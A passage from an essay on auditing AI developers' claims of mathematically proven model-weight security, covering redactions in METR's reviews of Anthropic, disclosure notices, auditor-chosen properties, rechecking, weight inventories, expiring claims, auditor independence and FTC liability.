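A second case involved how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public wording was true of the central estimate but hid how close it was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in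 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Withholding one line can do even more damage to a proof. Suppose a company has proved that

*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂ ∧ *A*₃ ⇒ no outsider can read the weights

and redacts *A*₃. If *A*₃ is "the compiler works correctly", most readers would accept it. If it is "no attacker has entered the internal network", the theorem is nearly useless against the attackers who matter most. A reader can't tell which it is.

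Companies do have legitimate secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe.

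An auditor of weight security could adopt the same rule. The auditor could write, "The conclusion depends on one assumption that the company has asked us not to publish." A thief would learn nothing from this, and customers would know to ask more questions. The auditor should also compare the public summary with the confidential report. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report in March 2026, METR promised to publish an update if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions.

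### Publishing the theorem, its assumptions and its gaps

The most useful safeguard against exaggerated descriptions is a short notice next to every public claim of proof. For Tamarack, the invented developer with 14 buckets of weights, it might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Proved | Under the access policies in force from January 1 to December 31, only three service roles could read the files in 14 storage buckets. |
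| Assumed | AWS applied the policies correctly. Only our own programs could act as the three roles. |
| Not covered | Copies of the weights elsewhere, what the three programs do with the weights, and theft of hardware. |
| Rechecked by | Our auditor, with a different solver, on every version of the policies. |
| Lapses if | A check fails or doesn't run, or anyone finds a copy outside the 14 buckets. |

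A company that understands its proof well enough to advertise it could probably write this in a few days.

The serious objection to the "not covered" row is that it helps a thief somewhat in deciding where to look. But the categories are obvious to anyone planning such a theft. The names of the buckets and roles would help much more, and the notice doesn't need them. If the company discovers a specific hole, it can keep the details confidential until it has fixed the hole, with a deadline the auditor enforces. Meanwhile, it should withdraw any claim the hole makes false.

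Disclosure also makes auditors easier to judge. Cotra argues that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. If the evidence includes a proof, part of it is a theorem a few lines long, which a company can often publish without revealing much else.

### Letting the auditor choose what to prove

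A notice can be completely honest and still describe a theorem that hardly matters. Suppose a company considers 20 security properties and finds that only 12 hold. If it publishes those 12, readers see a perfect record. If an auditor instead picks five of the 20 at random, the chance that all five hold is

C(12, 5) / C(20, 5) = 792 / 15,504 ≈ 5%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An auditor who knows what thieves usually try should do better than random selection.

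For access policies and network routes, this takes an expert a few hours. For a program such as the gateway, a new property may need a new proof, which the company will have to pay for. AI has reduced that cost, but the auditor should still concentrate on a few important properties.

Companies will object that an outside auditor may choose the wrong properties. For example, an auditor could demand that no external account can read any bucket, even though a partner has a legitimate reason to read one. The company should be able to argue for changing the property, and the audit report should include both the original property and the reason for any change. A standards body could also publish a list of properties for auditors to choose from. That would make companies easier to compare and save each auditor from writing specifications from scratch, though companies would then know which properties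 to prepare for.

The right to choose has to last until the end of the audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check during METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but what matters to readers is that METR disclosed the change. A contract for a weight-security audit should guarantee the auditor's right to disclose such changes.

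### Rerunning the proof

Independent rechecking catches invented proofs, outdated ones, and results from a faulty solver. Most access policies take very little computing time to recheck, and even the Nitro proof took only half an hour on a laptop. The main expense is paying a specialist, who has to understand the theorem. The specialist can work on the company's premises and leave with only the result, which weakens the objection that rechecking would expose confidential information.

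Rechecking a trivial theorem makes it look more important, a drawback companies are unlikely to mention, and "independently verified" is even better for marketing than "proved". The specialist should therefore publish a plain description of the theorem, without giving the company a veto. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It didn't veto or redact anything, and the reviewers' conclusions stayed the same, but readers have to take the reviewers' word for this.

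### Finding every copy of the weights

A complete inventory of the copies of a model's weights stops a company from proving properties of its best-protected copy without disclosing the others. It is also the safeguard that takes the most work, because the auditor has to repeat the search as researchers create new copies.

The auditor can measure how good the search is. Before it starts, someone independent of the search team hides 20 harmless decoy files the size of a model in different parts of the company's systems. If the team finds all 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such files, because a worse search would find all 20 less than 5% of the time:

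0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%

This applies only to copies that resemble the decoys, not to a copy in a data center that the company conceals.

A full inventory would show attackers where to find every copy, as security staff may point out, so the list should stay at the company. The auditor should publish only how many copies it found and how much storage nobody could account for.

### Making claims expire

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically. Applied to proofs, the same rule would stop a company from advertising a proof long after the system has changed. If the company has to withdraw the claim itself, it may put this off because it is busy or embarrassed.

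Monitoring costs little, but false alarms could be a nuisance. If a claim depends on 30 monitored conditions and each gives a false alarm once every two years, the claim will lapse needlessly about 15 times a year. Customers would soon ignore the lapses. The company might then loosen the conditions, so any change to them should need the auditor's approval.

Attackers could also learn from a public lapse that something is wrong. To reduce this risk, the company could tell the auditor and its customers immediately and update the public page a few days later. Attackers might still hear about the lapse from a customer. But the company doesn't have to reveal which condition failed, and attackers who are already inside the system don't need the lapse to know that something is wrong.

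### Checking the auditors

All these safeguards depend on the auditor actually doing the work. The AICPA can discipline members who break professional standards, but a software vendor that prepares the evidence may not be a member. Reviewers who look only at an auditor's paperwork may also miss a well-presented fabrication.

A better test would resemble the insecure online shop that Rahaman and colleagues built. An oversight body could set up a fake developer with a cloud account, leave one storage bucket of dummy weights out of the inventory, and weaken one specification. Auditors who reported no exceptions would have to explain why. Testing audits of cloud settings this way would be fairly inexpensive, but it couldn't test how an auditor interviews staff or inspects a building.

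Changing who pays the auditor may matter more. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and those factories reduced their pollution.

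AI developers would resist random assignment of auditors because an auditor sees some of their most sensitive secrets. Using a small pool of vetted firms would partly address this, but few firms understand both formal proofs and weight security, and some of those already sell advice to developers. Illinois has chosen the easier option of having developers choose and pay their own auditors.

Evaluators who charge no fee can still be under pressure from the companies they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of research speed, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. A legal right of access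 would probably do more for an evaluator's independence than a ban on fees.

### Liability for misleading claims

Legal liability gives executives a reason to ask their engineers what "proved" means before using the word in an advertisement. US authorities have already acted on exaggerated claims about AI. DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025) describes charges against Albert Saniger, founder of the start-up Nate. Prosecutors and the securities regulator allege that he raised about $42 million from investors with false and misleading statements about what the company's AI could do.

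The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is examining the largest AI developers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) said the agency was investigating possible violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios) reported that the agency also wanted executives to testify. A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that a company did anything wrong. Neither article mentions formal proofs.

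The FTC's rules would nevertheless fit a misleading claim of proof quite well. A practice can be deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision, and the agency doesn't have to show intent. A company that advertised "mathematically proven weight security" based on Tamarack's theorem could violate these rules even though the theorem is true. California's SB 53 also bans large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

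Holding companies liable takes time, and regulators would need experts who can read a theorem. Lawyers may also advise honest companies to publish less, since a detailed list of assumptions gives a plaintiff more to attack than a vague promise of "industry-leading security". Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving legal protection only to companies that accurately state the theorem, assumptions and exclusions wherever they advertise the proof.
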